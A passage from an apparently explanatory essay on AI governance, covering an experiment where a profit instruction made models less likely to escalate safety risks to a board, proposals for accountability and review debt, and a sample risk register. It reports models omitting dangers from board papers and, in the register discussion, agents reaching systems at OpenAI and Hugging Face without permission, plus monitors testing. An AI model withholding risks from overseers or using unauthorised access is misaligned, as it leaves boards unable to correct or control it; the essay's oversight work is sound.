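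So's experiment used three sets of instructions. The first did not state the company's goal. In the second, models read that their primary objective was to maximise profitability, along with a reminder not to escalate trivial matters or miss serious ones. The third also described the costs of both mistakes. The experiment repeated every combination of three documents, three sets of instructions and eight models 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

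| Instruction | Trials in which the model recommended telling the board |
|---|---|
| No stated goal | 74.4 per cent |
| Maximise profitability | 60.5 per cent |
| Maximise profitability, with the costs of both mistakes | 66.0 per cent |

Out of every thousand such documents, the plain profit instruction would keep the model from sending the board about 139 that it would otherwise have sent. The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99 per cent of their written reasoning. With the instruction, the share arguing that escalating made financial sense, for example because an accident would cost more than an investigation, fell from 56 to 46 per cent, while the share using financial reasons to dismiss the risk rose from 24 to 36 per cent.

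OpenAI's o4-mini became about 21 percentage points more likely to dismiss a risk, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer reduced the effect to about 3 points.

An instruction to pursue safety had no effect, and So argues from this that a model's judgment follows the direction of its objective. The result only partly fits that argument, because models that simply followed their objective should have become more cautious when told to pursue safety. Instructions to use "sound business judgment" also made them more permissive, so talk of business in general may matter as much as talk of profit.

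The result has other limitations. The test had no correct answer, so the models without a goal may have alerted the board too often. The effect disappeared when the danger was obvious. The models tested are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. The paper describes two of the three documents inconsistently. In one version the accidents are below the level regulators require companies to record, while in the other they are recordable but below the company's own threshold for telling the board. A model that didn't tell the board in the second case might have been following company policy.

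The experiment doesn't show that AI is hiding dangers from the directors of any real company, but boards can still take an easy precaution. They can find out what instructions the software that prepares their papers has been given, and ask a person to read a random sample of what it left out.

### Three questions and three measures

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions in public:

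1. Which people inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do once AI systems produce new ones too quickly for people to review?

An acceptable answer names a person, a date and a number, and describes a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. OpenAI could answer part of the first question fairly well, since the chair of its safety committee has testified to two formal requests for delay. It would struggle with the second, because its outside evaluators can't stop anything.

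The paper matches each question with a measure. For the first, a company records who made each important decision, who challenged it beforehand and what happened afterwards. The public sees a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff can object safely. For the second, a supervisor financed by a pooled fund works inside the company and has the authority to halt large training runs, certain releases, and agents working outside a closed test environment. For the third, the company publishes how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents that team had fixed in advance.

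Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, and its one review team needs five months for each. The first review ends five months after its model is ready, the second six months after, and the seventh 11 months after. By then the company has finished two newer models. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished work "review debt". Under their approach, the company would decide in advance which checks it must complete before the next step, and compare the two times to see when it was about to fall behind. They don't claim that checking must take less time than building, and a second team would clear this backlog.

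The paper discusses many objections to its own proposals. A company can start counting the building time late, or define the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. Someone whose name is on a decision may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who protects his record by refusing very sick patients. The supervisor would depend on the developer for information, and a contract binds only those who sign it. Supervisors with strong powers may also not use them. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measures before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they would benefit if companies took their advice.

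The published times are the most useful of the three measures and the easiest to adopt. One company can start alone without slowing down or revealing how its models work, which avoids most of the problem of competition. The times are also simple enough for a director with no technical training to follow. The named decision-maker suits managers better than the board, because directors decide by vote. At OpenAI on 27 June, a record naming that person would at least have shown who let the test continue, and why. The supervisor with power to stop work would have the largest effect, but is the least likely of the three to be introduced without a law.

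### A worked risk register

A risk register lists dangers and a named person responsible for watching each one. The version below turns the three risks into questions a board can't easily put off. The thresholds are invented, and a real board would need to set its own from several months of data.

| Risk | Indicator | Threshold | Who reports it | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission drift | Share of computing power used for safety research, under a fixed definition | More than a fifth below last year's average for two quarters running | The finance chief, after the internal auditor has checked the definition | The board restores the share, or votes to accept the lower one and publishes its reasons |
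| Capability-control gap | Agents reaching systems they have no permission to use, and planted test cases that monitors and reviewers miss | One confirmed case of access, or more than 1 per cent of planted cases missed | The head of security, directly to the safety committee's chair within 24 hours | The affected work stops until the committee votes to restart it |
| Pace set by rivals | Serious findings about the last model that remain open when training of the next is due to begin | One open finding | The head of evaluations, with a separate count from outside evaluators | The board delays the run, or accepts the finding by a recorded vote with reasons |

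To guard against mission drift, the board would have to act if safety research's share of computing power, say 10 per cent last year, stayed below 8 per cent for two quarters. Such a figure would have made OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team much easier to judge.

The company needs to run enough tests to show that its monitors meet the limit on missed cases. If they catch all of 300 planted cases, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 1 per cent of cases like those, because a system that missed 1 per cent would catch all 300 only about one time in 20. Catching all of 20 planted cases would show very little. Even a test with 300 cases doesn't show whether the monitors would catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

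If OpenAI had used the register, the safety committee would have learned of the 27 June alarm by the next day, provided that staff recognised the agents' internet access as unauthorised. That was 13 days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The directors might have misjudged the alarm as the on-call staff did, but the test would already have stopped, and somebody would have had to argue for restarting it.

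Pace is the hardest to measure, because a company under pressure can close a finding by calling it minor. The outside count is meant to expose this. The board should also record whether managers mentioned a rival's release when they asked to go ahead. One mention means little, but a year of them would show that the company was setting its schedule by its rivals' releases.

If the register's thresholds were so strict that it stopped work every week, directors would soon approve restarts without reading the papers. But they couldn't tell whether a register that never stopped anything was working, so they should test it with a case they plant themselves.

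Each quarter, a company could publish which thresholds it crossed, what the board decided and how long each stoppage lasted. A listed company could put this in its quarterly report, where a false statement carries legal penalties. The public doesn't need the technical details, some of which would help attackers.

Company lawyers may resist keeping this register, because shareholders could use it in court. But the shareholders of Blue Bell and Boeing were able to pursue their lawsuits because the boards' records showed so little about safety. The register is a legal risk mainly for directors who read it and do nothing, because those who record a warning and respond to it are well protected, even if their response turns out to be wrong.
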